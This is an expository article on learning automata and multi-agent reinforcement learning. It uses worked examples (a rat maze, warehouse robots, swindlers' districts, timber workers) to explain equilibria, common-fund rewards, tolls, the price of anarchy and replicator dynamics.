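# When Many Locally Rewarded Learners Pursue the Designer's Objective

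## What does it mean for many separate learners to pursue one objective?

A learning automaton is a simple device that repeatedly picks one of a few actions and changes its future choices using only the reward it receives. Mathematicians and engineers have studied these devices since the early 1960s, at first singly and very soon in groups. In a group, each automaton's reward usually depends on what the others did in the same round, although the automaton has no information about them. The designer's objective measures how well the group performs as a whole, for example in producing high total output or keeping queues short, so it depends on what all the learners do together. The theory is about when learners that respond only to their own rewards will maximize this objective.

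Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, pose the question for any large system of reinforcement learners (programs that learn from reward by trial and error) with little or no central control, not only automata. They call the designer's objective the "world utility". Automata are still the best place to start, because one can follow every step of their learning by hand.

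*Puppets Without Strings* (Varshavsky and Pospelov, 1988), a popular Soviet account of the subject, uses the telephone network to explain why a system might not be controlled entirely from the centre. The network had no single designer. It grew as smaller networks joined up, and each company in it has its own goals. Negotiating every connection would take too long, and a rigid plan can't handle calls that arrive at random. Instead, the companies are coordinated locally, through payments to one another that depend on how much traffic each section carries and how well it carries it.

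### One learner and its reward

The early work took its basic problem from animal psychology. A hungry rat comes to the fork of a T-shaped maze. Both passages lead to food, but each may also give the rat an electric shock, with a fixed probability that differs between the two. Varshavsky and Pospelov put the probabilities at 0.9 on the right and 0.4 on the left. A rat that chose by coin toss would average 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65 shocks per run, and a rat that always went left would average 0.4. The Soviet school called any behaviour that does better than the coin toss "expedient". Real rats learn to do this after some training, provided the two probabilities are not too close.

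Mikhail Tsetlin, a Moscow mathematician and engineer, wanted to know how complicated a device must be to do as well. A single whole number is enough memory. *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) describes a version with two actions and 2N states, numbered 1 to 2N. States 1 to N produce the first action (say, left), and states N+1 to 2N produce the second (right). Each round runs as follows.

1. The automaton performs the action that belongs to its current state.
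2. After a reward it moves one state deeper into its half, towards state 1 or state 2N. If it is already at the end, it stays there.
3. After a penalty it moves one state towards the middle. From state N or N+1 that step crosses the border, so the next action is the other one.

With N = 3, an automaton at the far end of the left half needs three penalties in a row before it tries the right-hand passage. An automaton that has just crossed over goes back after one penalty.

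How well this works depends on N. For the maze, rewards outnumber shocks by 0.6 to 0.4 in the automaton's left half, so in the long run it occupies each deeper state there 1.5 times as often as the shallower state next to it. In the right half the ratio is 0.1 to 0.9, and each deeper state gets only a ninth as many visits. The long-run shock rate is therefore about 0.55 for N = 1, 0.45 for N = 3 and 0.42 for N = 5, against the ideal of 0.4. Varshavsky and Pospelov report that the rate approaches the ideal as N grows, provided the best action is penalized no more than half the time. If it is penalized more often than that, penalties outnumber rewards in both halves, and the automaton keeps sliding back to the border however many states it has.

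A learner with a deep memory is slow to change, which helps only while its environment stays the same. Varshavsky and Pospelov describe computer experiments in which a learner's environment switched between two alternatives at random moments. Each switching rate had one best memory size, and larger memories did worse. This matters a lot when there are several learners, because each is a changing part of the others' environment.

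The other standard learner, the linear reward-inaction rule, keeps a list of probabilities, one for each action, and draws its action from that list. Write p(k) for the list in round k, r(k) for the reward in that round (a number from 0 to 1), and e for the list that has a 1 at the action just taken and 0 elsewhere. The step size b is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Then

p(k+1) = p(k) + b·r(k)·(e − p(k)).

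A rewarded action becomes more probable, in proportion to the reward, and the other actions give up the difference. A reward of zero changes nothing, hence "inaction". Take b = 0.1 and a learner in the maze that starts at even odds, counting a run without a shock as a reward of 1:

- It goes left and gets no shock. The probability of left becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55, and right falls to 0.45.
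- It goes right and gets a shock. The reward is 0, so the probabilities stay at 0.55 and 0.45.
- It goes right again and this time gets away with it. Right becomes 0.45 + 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.505, and left falls to 0.495.

After three runs the learner slightly favours the worse passage because of one lucky trip, but on average its updates favour the better one. Let p be the probability of going left. With probability p the learner goes left, and p rises by b(1 − p) times the reward. With probability 1 − p it goes right, and p falls by bp times the reward. The expected change in p is therefore b·p·(1 − p) times the average reward for left minus the average reward for right. At even odds in the maze, this is 0.1 × 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.0125 per run, in favour of left.

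The factor p(1 − p) also shows the rule's weakness. It approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1, and a learner that has become certain never tries anything else. *Learning Automata* (Kaelbling, 1996) states that the rule always ends with all the probability on one action, sometimes the wrong one, but that a small enough b makes the chance of error as small as one likes. Four lucky trips to the right, starting from even odds, raise the probability of right to 0.97 when b is 0.5 but only to 0.67 when b is 0.1. A smaller b also makes learning slower.

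Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata*, note that the first engineering papers on the rule reported that it always finds the best action, and later work corrected this to "as nearly as desired". They also point out that adding a matching reduction after each penalty weakens the guarantee, even though it looks like a more informative way to learn. The learner still reliably does better than choosing at random, but it no longer closes in on the best action.

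### From Moscow to the 1974 survey

The reward-inaction rule first appeared in mathematical psychology, as a model of how animals and people learn. Shapiro and Narendra later arrived at it independently and brought it into engineering. Tsetlin's line of work began separately, with *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata* (Tsetlin, 1961), and moved on to groups almost at once. Tsetlin and Krylov submitted their short paper *Examples of games with automata* (1963) in October 1962. By the following summer, the Moscow group had a computer simulation of many automata competing for places. *Example of a game of many identical automata* (Ginsburg, Krylov and Tzetlin, 1964) describes this simulation and a variant in which the automata pooled their winnings.

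Varshavsky, who later co-wrote *Puppets Without Strings*, and Vorontsova then showed that a device that adjusts its probabilities can work with fewer states than one with fixed transitions. Most of the material in Narendra and Thathachar's survey builds on that idea. The survey also gave the field the name "learning automata", which replaced the earlier term "variable-structure stochastic automata". Narendra and Thathachar had much less to report on groups of learners. They called the results "few and limited", and most of those they cited concerned two players with opposed interests.

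### Two learners and one table

Several learners can share one environment. In the basic model of Varshavsky and Pospelov, no automaton can distinguish the other automata from the rest of its environment. In each round, every learner acts, their actions together produce an outcome, and each learner receives a reward. The joint action is the list of all the learners' actions in one round. A learner's local reward is the reward it receives and learns from, which need not equal the designer's objective.

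In an invented example, two warehouse robots each choose between carrying small boxes and going to a large crate that takes two robots to lift. The designer's objective is the total value moved. If only one robot carries boxes, it moves a value of 0.5. If both carry boxes, they get in each other's way and move 0.3 each. A robot that goes to the crate alone moves nothing. If both go, they move the crate, worth 0.9, and each gets credit for half.

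| Joint action (A, B) | Value credited to A | Value credited to B | Designer's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| boxes, boxes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| boxes, crate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| crate, boxes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| crate, crate | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.9** |

Both kinds of learner can play this game. A reward-inaction learner can use a reward of 0.45 directly. A Tsetlin automaton accepts only reward or penalty, so it instead receives a reward in 45 per cent of rounds, which gives the same average.

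The designer still has to decide how to reward the robots. One option is to give each robot the value credited to it. Another is shared reward, in which every learner receives the same reward, here the number in the last column. (Game theorists call this common payoff, and the early Soviet papers called it a common fund.) The two options produce different games, even though the table describes the same warehouse in both cases.

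A Nash equilibrium is a joint action, or a set of strategies, from which no learner gains by changing alone. A strategy here means a fixed set of probabilities for choosing among one's actions. A Nash equilibrium may be a poor outcome for every learner, one they could all improve on by changing together. But separate learners can change together only by coincidence.

### Three ways to miss the objective

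Suppose first that the designer rewards each robot with its own credited value. If B is on the boxes, A gets 0.3 from boxes and 0 from the crate. If B is at the crate, A gets 0.5 from boxes and 0.45 from the crate. Boxes give A the higher reward in both cases, and the same holds for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to carry boxes, for a total of 0.6. This is not the outcome the designer wanted. The fault is in the rewards, not the learning, so robots that learn better will reach this outcome more reliably.

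Varshavsky and Pospelov give a larger example, in which swindlers from a comic novel by Ilf and Petrov divide the country into districts. One district yields 100 roubles a month and the others 40 each, and swindlers in the same district split its yield equally. With ten swindlers and plenty of districts, two end up sharing the rich one, since 50 roubles is more than 40. The rest stay away because a third swindler there would get only 33. Together the ten earn 420 roubles a month. If one of the pair moved to an empty district, the total would rise to 460, but that swindler would lose 10 roubles a month. When automata play this game, their average winnings rise with the size of their memory, but only up to the equilibrium value of 42 roubles each.

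Suppose the designer gives each robot the shared reward. Both robots choosing the crate is a Nash equilibrium, because a robot that left would see its reward fall from 0.9 to 0.5. Both robots choosing the boxes is still an equilibrium, because a robot that left for the crate would see its reward fall from 0.6 to 0.5. Under shared reward, a joint action that no single learner can improve by changing alone is called a mode. The best joint action is always a mode, but here there is a second mode worth a third less, and learning can stop there even though the rewards are right.

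Which mode the robots reach depends on their starting probabilities and on chance. If B goes to the crate with probability q, A's expected reward is 0.5 + 0.4q from the crate and 0.6 − 0.1q from the boxes, so the crate is better only when q is above 0.2. Two reward-inaction learners that each start with a 0.1 probability of going to the crate will drift, on average, towards the boxes, and as each does so, the crate becomes less rewarding for the other. The convergence theorems for shared reward guarantee only that the learners reach a mode, which may not be the best one.

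Both failures end with two robots carrying boxes, so an observer cannot tell them apart from the final behaviour alone. We can tell them apart by starting both robots at the crate, with a little experimentation left in their behaviour. Robots rewarded for their own results drift away from the crate, while robots with the shared reward tend to stay. The first failure calls for different rewards, but the second may need only a better learning rule or a better starting point. An unintended equilibrium is an equilibrium of either kind in which the designer's objective is below its maximum.

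Learning may also never settle. Suppose A is rewarded when the two robots choose the same action and B is rewarded when they choose differently. Whatever the joint action, one robot would do better to switch, and once it did, the other would. The game has an equilibrium in which both choose at random with even odds, but it has no joint action on which the learners can settle. The success that Narendra and Thathachar reported for opposed players was in games whose reward tables, unlike this one's, have a single saddle point, a joint action that neither player can improve on alone. In those games, automata with no knowledge of the table came as close as desired to the result that classical game theory prescribes for fully informed players.

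A folktale in Varshavsky and Pospelov shows how learning can lead to mistakes. Simple Simon weeps at a wedding and is beaten for it, so he dances at the next gathering, which is a funeral. If weddings and funerals alternate, he is wrong every time because he applies the lesson of the last gathering to the next one. The order of events in the folktale doesn't depend on what Simon does. In a group of learners, however, each learner's surroundings consist partly of other learners that are also adjusting, so acting on a lesson can make it out of date.

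Researchers still face the difficulties that those early devices first exposed. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists four central challenges for the modern field: choosing among several equilibria, dealing with surroundings that shift as the other learners learn, working out whose action earned a reward, and coping with large numbers of learners. A shared reward makes the last two harder, because each learner's contribution becomes a smaller part of the signal as the number of learners grows.

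## What happens when each learner is paid only for its own results?

Rewarding each learner only for its own results can lead the group away from the designer's objective if one learner's success comes partly at the others' expense. For example, the second swindler in the rich district earns more there than elsewhere but adds nothing to the total, because the district yields the same amount however many people work it.

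With one rich district, twelve poor ones and ten swindlers, Varshavsky and Pospelov count 898,128,000 Nash equilibria. This is the product of 45 possible pairs of swindlers for the rich district, 495 ways to choose eight poor districts and 40,320 ways to assign the other eight swindlers to them. All of these equilibria give the same total of 420 roubles, against a possible 460, so the group would not gain by reaching a different one.

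### A hundred workers and two timber sites

The district game is a little artificial, since extra people usually add something. In the other main example in Varshavsky and Pospelov, 100 workers each choose between two timber sites. If X of them work at site A, together they earn 400X − 0.02X³ roubles a month, and Y workers at site B earn 280Y − 0.4Y². Workers at the same site split the money equally, so the wage is 400 − 0.02X² at A and 280 − 0.4Y at B. The same game could describe computing jobs choosing between processors. Ginzburg and Tsetlin (1965), in *Some Examples of Simulation of the Collective Behavior of Automata*, used simulated games of this general kind to allocate computer resources in a simple case.

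With 80 workers at A and 20 at B, both wages are 272 roubles. A worker who moved from B to A would get 268.78, and one who moved from A to B would get 271.60, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If one worker moved from A to B anyway, total earnings would rise by about 243 roubles, even though he would lose 0.40 roubles. Each of the 20 workers already at B would also lose 0.40 roubles, but each of the 79 left at A would gain 3.18.

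Shifting one more worker from B to A changes the total by roughly 200 − 0.8X − 0.06X² roubles, which reaches zero at X = 51.45. The best whole-number split is 51 and 49.

| Workers at A / B | Wage at A | Wage at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20 (equilibrium) | 272.00 | 272.00 | 27,200 |
| 51 / 49 (best) | 347.98 | 260.40 | 30,507 |

The book gives the best total as 30,488 because it rounds the wages first. The best split can't last while workers keep what their own site earns, because anyone at B could earn about 85 roubles a month more by moving to A.

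### Pooling the earnings

A common fund collects everything the group earns and pays each member an equal share. Each learner's pay is a fixed fraction of the total, so no learner can raise its own pay by moving away from the best joint action. With the workers split 51 and 49, each gets 305.07 roubles. A worker who moved from B to A would lower everyone's pay, including his own, by about a third of a kopek. Varshavsky and Pospelov call the pooled timber game a Goore game.

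Shared reward can have several modes, as the warehouse robots showed, but it has no bad ones in these two games. The timber total has a single peak as workers shift from one site to the other. In the district game, whenever two swindlers share a district, one of them can raise the total by moving to an empty district. If the rich district is empty, any swindler can raise the total by moving there.

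People have other ways to reach the same total. Varshavsky and Pospelov consider two of the novel's swindlers, Balaganov in the 100-rouble district and Panikovsky in a 40-rouble one. Without an agreement, Panikovsky moves in and each gets 50. Balaganov could instead pay him 10 roubles a month to stay away, which leaves Balaganov with 90 and Panikovsky with 50. They could also average 70 each by regularly swapping districts or by pooling their takings. Both arrangements require trust, and Panikovsky is hard to trust. Pooling also requires someone to run the fund.

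### Pooling needs enough memory

An automaton paid from a common fund has difficulty detecting the effect of its own action. Varshavsky and Pospelov report that in the district game, a common fund lowers the automata's average winnings if their memory is below a certain size and raises them if it is above that size.

The two-swindler game is small enough to show this by direct calculation. Let each round bring a win or a loss of 200 roubles, with the odds set to give the right average. An average of 100 roubles means winning 75 per cent of the time, and an average of 40 means winning 60 per cent. Each man's result comes from a separate draw. An automaton with N = 1 changes district after every loss. Following the chances of each joint action from round to round gives these long-run averages per man:

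| Memory | Each keeps his own takings | Common fund |
|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 55.1 | 53.9 |
| Very large N | 50 | 70 |

With N = 1, the fund does slight harm. When the two men are in different districts and keep their own takings, the man in the rich district loses 25 per cent of the time and the man in the poor district loses 40 per cent, so the man in the poor district is more likely to move. Under the fund, both lose 32.5 per cent of the time, so the man in the rich district is just as likely to move as the other. As a result, both men are in the poor district in 22 per cent of rounds, up from 17 per cent without the fund.

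With a deep memory, the players spend nearly all their time in the joint action they take longest to abandon. Volkonskii (1965), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Behavior of Elementary Automata in a Game*, showed that one can then follow such a game approximately through the players' actions alone, ignoring their internal states. If the men keep their own takings, Panikovsky abandons the poor district (40 per cent losses) sooner than either man abandons a shared rich one (37.5 per cent), so they spend nearly all their time sharing the rich district. Under the fund, being in different districts brings the fewest losses, so they stay apart.

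Under a common fund, the larger the group, the harder it is for each learner to detect the effect of its own choices. Suppose ten swindlers work separate poor districts and one moves to the empty rich district. If he keeps his own takings, his average rises from 40 to 100 roubles and his winning rate from 60 to 75 per cent. Under a common fund, his average rises from 40 to 46 roubles and his winning rate from 60 to 61.5 per cent. Because these differences are a tenth as large, he needs roughly a hundred times as many rounds to detect them.

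Varshavsky and Pospelov give an example with human workers. A young woman at a chemical plant takes instrument readings, and all the workers get a bonus when the plant's output is up to standard. For two months she reads a novel at work, barely glances at the instruments and still gets the bonus. When she finishes the novel, she starts doing the job properly, but that month a fault elsewhere in the plant costs everyone the bonus. She would reasonably conclude that her work makes no difference. Tsetlin called this "the negative effect of levelling and inadequate consciousness", though Varshavsky and Pospelov think ability matters more here than consciousness.

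In *Method for asymptotic investigation of games between automata*, Gurvich (1975) announced disproofs of the earlier solutions for both placement games and common-fund games, so the general curves of winnings against memory are better treated as simulation findings than as theorems. The two-swindler figures don't depend on those solutions, but they cover only one very small case.

### More memory can make things worse

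A larger memory helps the ten swindlers when they keep their own takings. In the timber game it does the opposite.

Suppose each timber worker wins or loses 400 roubles in each round, again with odds that make the average equal the wage at the worker's site. With N = 1, a worker changes site after every loss. If 63 workers are at A and 37 at B, the wage at A is 321 roubles, so a worker there loses in about 10 per cent of rounds. The wage at B is 265 roubles, so a worker there loses in about 17 per cent of rounds. About six workers therefore leave each site in every round, and the numbers hold steady even though the wages differ. Varshavsky and Pospelov call this balance the Antos point. The average wage there is 300 roubles (the book gives 299 because of rounding), well above the 272 at the Nash equilibrium.

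A deeper memory magnifies differences in the loss rate. If q is the chance of a loss at a site and r = (1 − q)/q, a Tsetlin automaton with memory N stays there for an average of (1/q)(1 + r + … + r^(N−1)) rounds. At the resting point the number leaving each site equals the number arriving. For a workforce large enough that chance averages out, this gives:

| Memory N | Workers at A (%) | Average wage | Average stay at A (rounds) |
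|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 300 | 10 |
| 2 | 68 | 295 | 76 |
| 3 | 71 | 291 | 460 |
| 5 | 74 | 286 | 15,000 |
| No limit | 80 | 272 | No limit |

Workers with more memory are better at finding the site that yields more, and they crowd it. The simplest automata do better as a group because their mistakes happen to keep more of them at B. More memory also slows the group down. As the last column shows, workers with N = 5 change site so rarely that the yields could easily change before the group settles.

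Simpler learners do better in this game because of where its three points lie. The best split has 51 workers at A, the Antos point has 63 and the equilibrium has 80, so every increase in memory moves the group further from the best split. More memory helps in a game where the equilibrium lies between the other two points. If the best split lies between the Antos point and the equilibrium, some intermediate amount of memory reaches it without a common fund. The effect also depends on the learning rule. A reward-inaction learner that still tries both sites stops drifting, on average, only when both pay the same, so a large group of these learners with small steps heads for the equilibrium of 80 at A and 20 at B from the start.

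### Taxing the crowded site

The designer can also leave the learners alone and change what the sites pay. Varshavsky and Pospelov propose taking 2,250 roubles a month from site A as a whole and giving the money to site B. With 50 workers at each site that is 45 roubles a head, and it turns wages of 350 and 260 into 305 at both. Equal wages with equal numbers make this a Nash equilibrium and the Antos point at once, so the simplest automata and those with the deepest memory can both rest there. The total is 30,500 roubles, 7 short of the maximum. Moving money between the sites doesn't change the total for any given split, so the best split stays where it was. (The book's formula for the winning odds has twice the right coefficient for the tax, but the sum in roubles is correct.)

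A fixed sum has a drawback that the book does not discuss. If only a few workers are at A, each pays a large share of the tax. With fewer than about 20 people at A, site B pays more and the rest move there too. Once all 100 are at B, they earn 240 roubles each, and nobody will go to A alone and pay 2,250. The tax has then created an unintended equilibrium with total earnings of 24,000 roubles, which is worse than having no tax.

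A charge of 87 roubles on each worker at A avoids this. With 51 workers at A and 49 at B, each takes home 260.98 roubles at A or 260.40 at B, and nobody gains by moving. If everyone were at B, a worker could move to A and keep 313 roubles, so the bad equilibrium is gone. But the workers now take home about 261 roubles each, less than the 272 they had before the charge. They come out ahead only if someone returns the 4,437 roubles collected to them in equal shares. *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (2020) proves, for a broad family of games with very many small players of one type, that the right prices on resources maximize the total and that players keep no more after paying them than they had without prices.

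The per-head charge approximates the net harm a worker does to the others by being at A instead of B. A difference reward, which is the designer's objective minus what it would have been without that learner, builds such a charge into the reward. Someone has to know the yields of both sites well enough to set a tax, and Varshavsky and Pospelov accept that this has to happen centrally. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) adds that tolls are much harder to choose for a finite number of players than for a continuous flow, because games with finitely many players generally have several equilibria.

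### The price of anarchy

Whether any of these remedies is worth the trouble depends on how much the group loses without one. *Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) introduced the standard measure of this loss, the price of anarchy, which is the cost at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. For gains, *Inefficiencies in Cost and Market Sharing Games* (Kesselheim, 2020) instead divides the best possible gain by the gain at the worst equilibrium, so that 1 still means no loss and larger numbers are worse.

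The price of anarchy is 460/420, or about 1.10, in the district game and 30,507/27,200, or about 1.12, in the timber game. For the warehouse robots rewarded for their own results, it is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5.

With other numbers, the best total in the district game could be a larger multiple of the equilibrium total, but never more than twice it. Kesselheim proves this for market-sharing games, in which firms choose markets and split the demand as the swindlers split a district. In any equilibrium, each swindler earns at least what he would get by going to the district that the best plan gives him, and if that district is empty, he would get all of it. The equilibrium total is therefore at least the combined worth of the planned districts that are empty. It is also at least the combined worth of the planned districts that are occupied, because it includes their full worth. The best total is the sum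 of these two amounts, so it is at most twice the equilibrium total.

Brethouwer (2018), in *The quality of equilibria in generalized market sharing games*, tightened the limit to exactly 2 − 1/n for n players, which is 1.9 for ten swindlers. The swindlers come close to this limit if the rich district yields just over 400 roubles. All ten then crowd into it for slightly more than 40 each, while the best plan would bring in just over 760.

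Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, gives conditions, due originally to Vetta, under which a wider family of games reaches at least half the maximum at every equilibrium:

- Each player's reward is at least what that player adds to the objective.
- The rewards sum to no more than the objective.
- Additions to the objective have diminishing returns.
- An extra contribution never lowers the objective.

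The timber game violates only the last of these, because output at A starts to fall with the 83rd worker. The robot example violates the diminishing-returns condition, because the crate is worth nothing until a second robot arrives, and without that condition the loss has no limit. If the crate were worth 6 instead of 0.9, two robots carrying boxes would still be at an equilibrium, because one that went to the crate alone would move nothing, and the price of anarchy would be 10.

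Splitting a cost can be just as bad. Kesselheim describes n players who each choose one of two links and split its fixed cost equally with everyone else using it. One link costs n and the other slightly more than 1. If everyone is on the expensive link, each pays 1, and a player who switched alone would pay slightly more than 1. The group can therefore stay on the expensive link, paying almost n times the necessary cost.

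### Bounds for congestion games

Most of the known bounds concern costs in congestion games. In such a game, each player chooses some resources from a set, as a driver chooses the roads that make up a route. The cost of using a resource depends only on how many players use it. These games always have a joint action that is a Nash equilibrium.

The best-known bound is 5/2. It applies to finitely many players of equal weight when each resource's cost is affine (a constant plus a multiple of the number of users) and the designer cares about the sum of all players' costs. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias proved it in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* (2005), at the same time as another group. Their proof is short if a resource's cost equals its number of users. Let resource e have n users at the equilibrium and m users in the best plan.

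1. A player's cost at the equilibrium is no more than it would be after switching alone to that player's part in the best plan. Each resource there would then have at most n + 1 users.
2. Adding this up over all players, the equilibrium cost C, which is the sum of n² over all resources, is at most the sum of m(n + 1).
3. For whole numbers, m(n + 1) is never more than n²/3 + 5m²/3. If C* is the cost of the best plan, then C ≤ C/3 + 5C*/3, and so C ≤ (5/2)C*.

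With three or more players, some games reach this limit exactly. In the paper's example, each player can use two resources alone, at a cost of 2. At the bad equilibrium, each uses three resources and shares two of them with one other player, at a cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. If only one player switched back to its original pair, it would share one resource with two others and the second with one other. Its cost would still be 3 + 2 = 5, so no player gains by switching.

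The number changes a lot with the conditions:

| Players | Costs | Designer wants to minimize | Price of anarchy at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many, equal weight | Affine | Sum of costs | 5/2 |
| N players with the same options | Affine | Sum of costs | (5N − 2)/(2N + 1) |
| Finitely many, different weights | Affine | Total weighted cost | about 2.62 |
| Very many, each negligible | Affine | Sum of costs | 4/3 |
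| N players with different options | Affine | Highest cost to any player | grows like √N |
| Finitely many, equal weight | Polynomial of degree d | Sum of costs | grows roughly like d to a multiple of d |
| Very many, each negligible | Polynomial of degree d | Sum of costs | grows like d/ln d |

The bounds for the sum of costs hold for networks of any shape, as *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games* (2020) notes, but simple networks can have lower ones. If each player picks one of several parallel links, the bound is 4/3 for linear costs and at most d + 1 for polynomials of degree d, according to results collected in *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (2008). *The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) shows that the bound for affine costs also falls towards 4/3 as the number of players n grows, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to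 1/n, provided that costs keep rising with use at some minimum rate.

Applying these figures to gains requires care. We can describe the timber game as a congestion game by treating each wage's shortfall from 400 roubles as a cost, which is 0.02X² at A and 120 + 0.4Y at B. The group's total cost is 12,800 roubles at equilibrium and 9,493 at the best split, so the price of anarchy is 1.35. The ratio was 1.12 before, although the workers, the wages and the loss of 3,307 roubles are the same, because only the zero point has changed. A price of anarchy therefore means little unless the designer has a natural zero for the objective.

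These are also worst cases, and ordinary cases are often much milder. Studies of real road networks had found a price of anarchy close to 1 in both light and heavy traffic. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) prove that it approaches 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy, for a large class of costs that includes all polynomials. But they also construct a three-link network where it stays a fixed distance or more above 1 at every level of traffic.

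### Learners that have not reached an equilibrium

Roughgarden shows that many of these bounds on equilibria hold even if the learners never reach an equilibrium. Step 1 of the 5/2 proof compares each player's cost only with the cost of one fixed alternative, its part in the best plan. The same comparison works for any learner with no regret, meaning one whose long-run average cost is no higher than that of the best single action it could have stuck to throughout. If every player learns in this way, the group's average cost over time is at most 5/2 times the minimum, even if its behaviour never settles. The guarantee of half the maximum for gains also carries over.

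*The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) states that the bounds cover a learning process only as long as its average regret is small. The simplest automata at the timber sites don't meet this condition. At the Antos point each of them averages 300 roubles a round, while a worker who always stayed at A would average 321. Their regret stays at 21 roubles a round, so the bounds don't cover them. Yet they come within 2 per cent of the best total, while workers who have no regret at the 80/20 equilibrium fall 11 per cent short of it.

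## Where do learners that share one reward settle?

Regret bounds limit how badly a group can do, but they don't show where a group using a particular learning rule will settle. Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar (1994) answered much of this question for reward-inaction learners in *Decentralized Learning of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Person Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information*. In their model, each learner receives its own reward between 0 and 1. These rewards may differ between learners, so shared reward is a special case.

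### From random steps to a smooth path

Let p_iq be the probability that learner i takes action q, and let h_iq be the average reward i would get from q if the other learners kept choosing actions with their current probabilities. h_iq is a sum over every combination of actions the others might choose, where each term is the combination's probability times i's average reward when i plays q and the others play that combination. In the warehouse example with shared reward, if robot B goes to the crate half the time, h for robot A is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7 for the crate and 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55 for the boxes. These values don't depend on A's own probabilities.

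The average change in p_iq over one round follows from the learning rule:

1. With probability p_iq the learner takes q. Its average reward is then h_iq, so p_iq rises by b(1 − p_iq)h_iq on average.
2. With probability p_is it takes some other action s, and p_iq falls by b·p_iq·h_is on average.
3. Together these give an average change of b·p_iq·[(1 − p_iq)h_iq − Σ p_is h_is], where the sum runs over the other actions.
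4. Since 1 − p_iq is the sum of the other actions' probabilities, the average change equals b·p_iq·Σ_s p_is(h_iq − h_is).

If each round takes up b units of time, then for very small b the path approaches the solution of

dp_iq/dt = p_iq Σ_s p_is (h_iq − h_is).

The sum is h_iq minus the learner's current average reward, so an action becomes more probable when its reward is above that average. With two actions, this is the formula for the rat in the maze, except that h now changes as the other learners change.

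Biologists call this equation the replicator equation. In biology, p_iq is the share of a population that belongs to type q, and a type spreads when its fitness exceeds the population's average. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, started from a version of Bush and Mosteller's psychological learning model and gave conditions under which its continuous-time limit is the replicator equation. When the conditions fail, the limit also contains an effect they call probability matching, a tendency to choose actions in proportion to how often each is rewarded.

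### Which resting points attract

At a resting point of the equation, no probability changes. Every joint action, good or bad, is a resting point when the learners choose it with certainty, because an action's probability can't grow from zero. The other resting points are mixtures in which all the actions a learner still uses give it the same expected reward. The resting points therefore include every Nash equilibrium, along with many points that are not Nash equilibria.

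Sastry and colleagues prove that learners starting close enough to any strict pure Nash equilibrium converge to it. "Pure" means that each learner takes one action with certainty, and "strict" means that any learner changing alone would lose by it. Near such an equilibrium, if an action earns a learner d less than its equilibrium action, the probability of taking it shrinks exponentially at a rate of about d. Under shared reward, the pair loses 0.4 when one robot leaves the crate and 0.1 when one leaves the boxes, so small deviations from the better mode die out four times as fast as those from the other.

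They also prove that a resting point is unstable if it is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose A is carrying boxes and B is at the crate, which gives a shared reward of 0.5. If A joined B, the reward would be 0.9. If A still has a 1 per cent chance of going to the crate, that chance grows at a rate of about 0.4, and the pair moves away from the resting point.

The 1994 theorems left the question of mixed equilibria open. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) summarizes the "folk theorem" of evolutionary game theory for the replicator equation. Under the folk theorem, only Nash equilibria are stable, and a point is both stable and attracting if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. A strict equilibrium must be pure, because a learner that mixes two actions must be indifferent between them. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*,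 Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) showed that non-strict equilibria cannot attract a much larger family of learners, called "follow the regularized leader", which favour the actions with the best record so far while keeping some weight on the rest. In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) extended the folk theorem's equivalence to step-by-step algorithms, including ones in which a learner observes only its own payoff.

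A strict equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as it is for the robots rewarded for their own results. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) contrasts this with mixed equilibria that are stable in a weaker sense, where learners that start nearby stay nearby. If we ignore the parts of each player's reward that its own action can't affect, no small joint change from such an equilibrium would make all the players better off. Some learners that smooth their choices can settle near these equilibria, though more slowly than at a strict one.

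### Why a potential function rules out cycles

Even when some points attract, the learners' path might circle forever without reaching one. Sastry and colleagues rule this out when a single function F of all the probabilities has slope h_iq with respect to each p_iq, or a fixed positive multiple of h_iq for each learner.

Take the slope to be h_iq itself. F then changes at the rate found by multiplying each slope by the speed of the corresponding probability and adding up:

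dF/dt = Σ_i Σ_q h_iq p_iq Σ_s p_is (h_iq − h_is).

Every pair of actions q and s appears twice in this sum, once in each order. Adding the two terms gives p_iq p_is(h_iq − h_is)², so

dF/dt = Σ_i Σ_(q<s) p_iq p_is (h_iq − h_is)².

F's rate of change is a sum of squares with non-negative weights, so F never falls. It stays constant only at resting points, where all the actions each learner uses give that learner the same reward. The path can't cycle, because F would have to return to an earlier value after rising. If every action starts with positive probability, the path therefore leads to Nash equilibria. It can't end at any other resting point, because near such a point some action unused there gives more reward than average, and its probability keeps growing.

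The learning equation depends only on the differences h_iq − h_is, so adding the same amount to all of a learner's average rewards doesn't change how it learns, even if that amount depends on what the others do. So and Ma call two games strategically equivalent when they differ only by such amounts.

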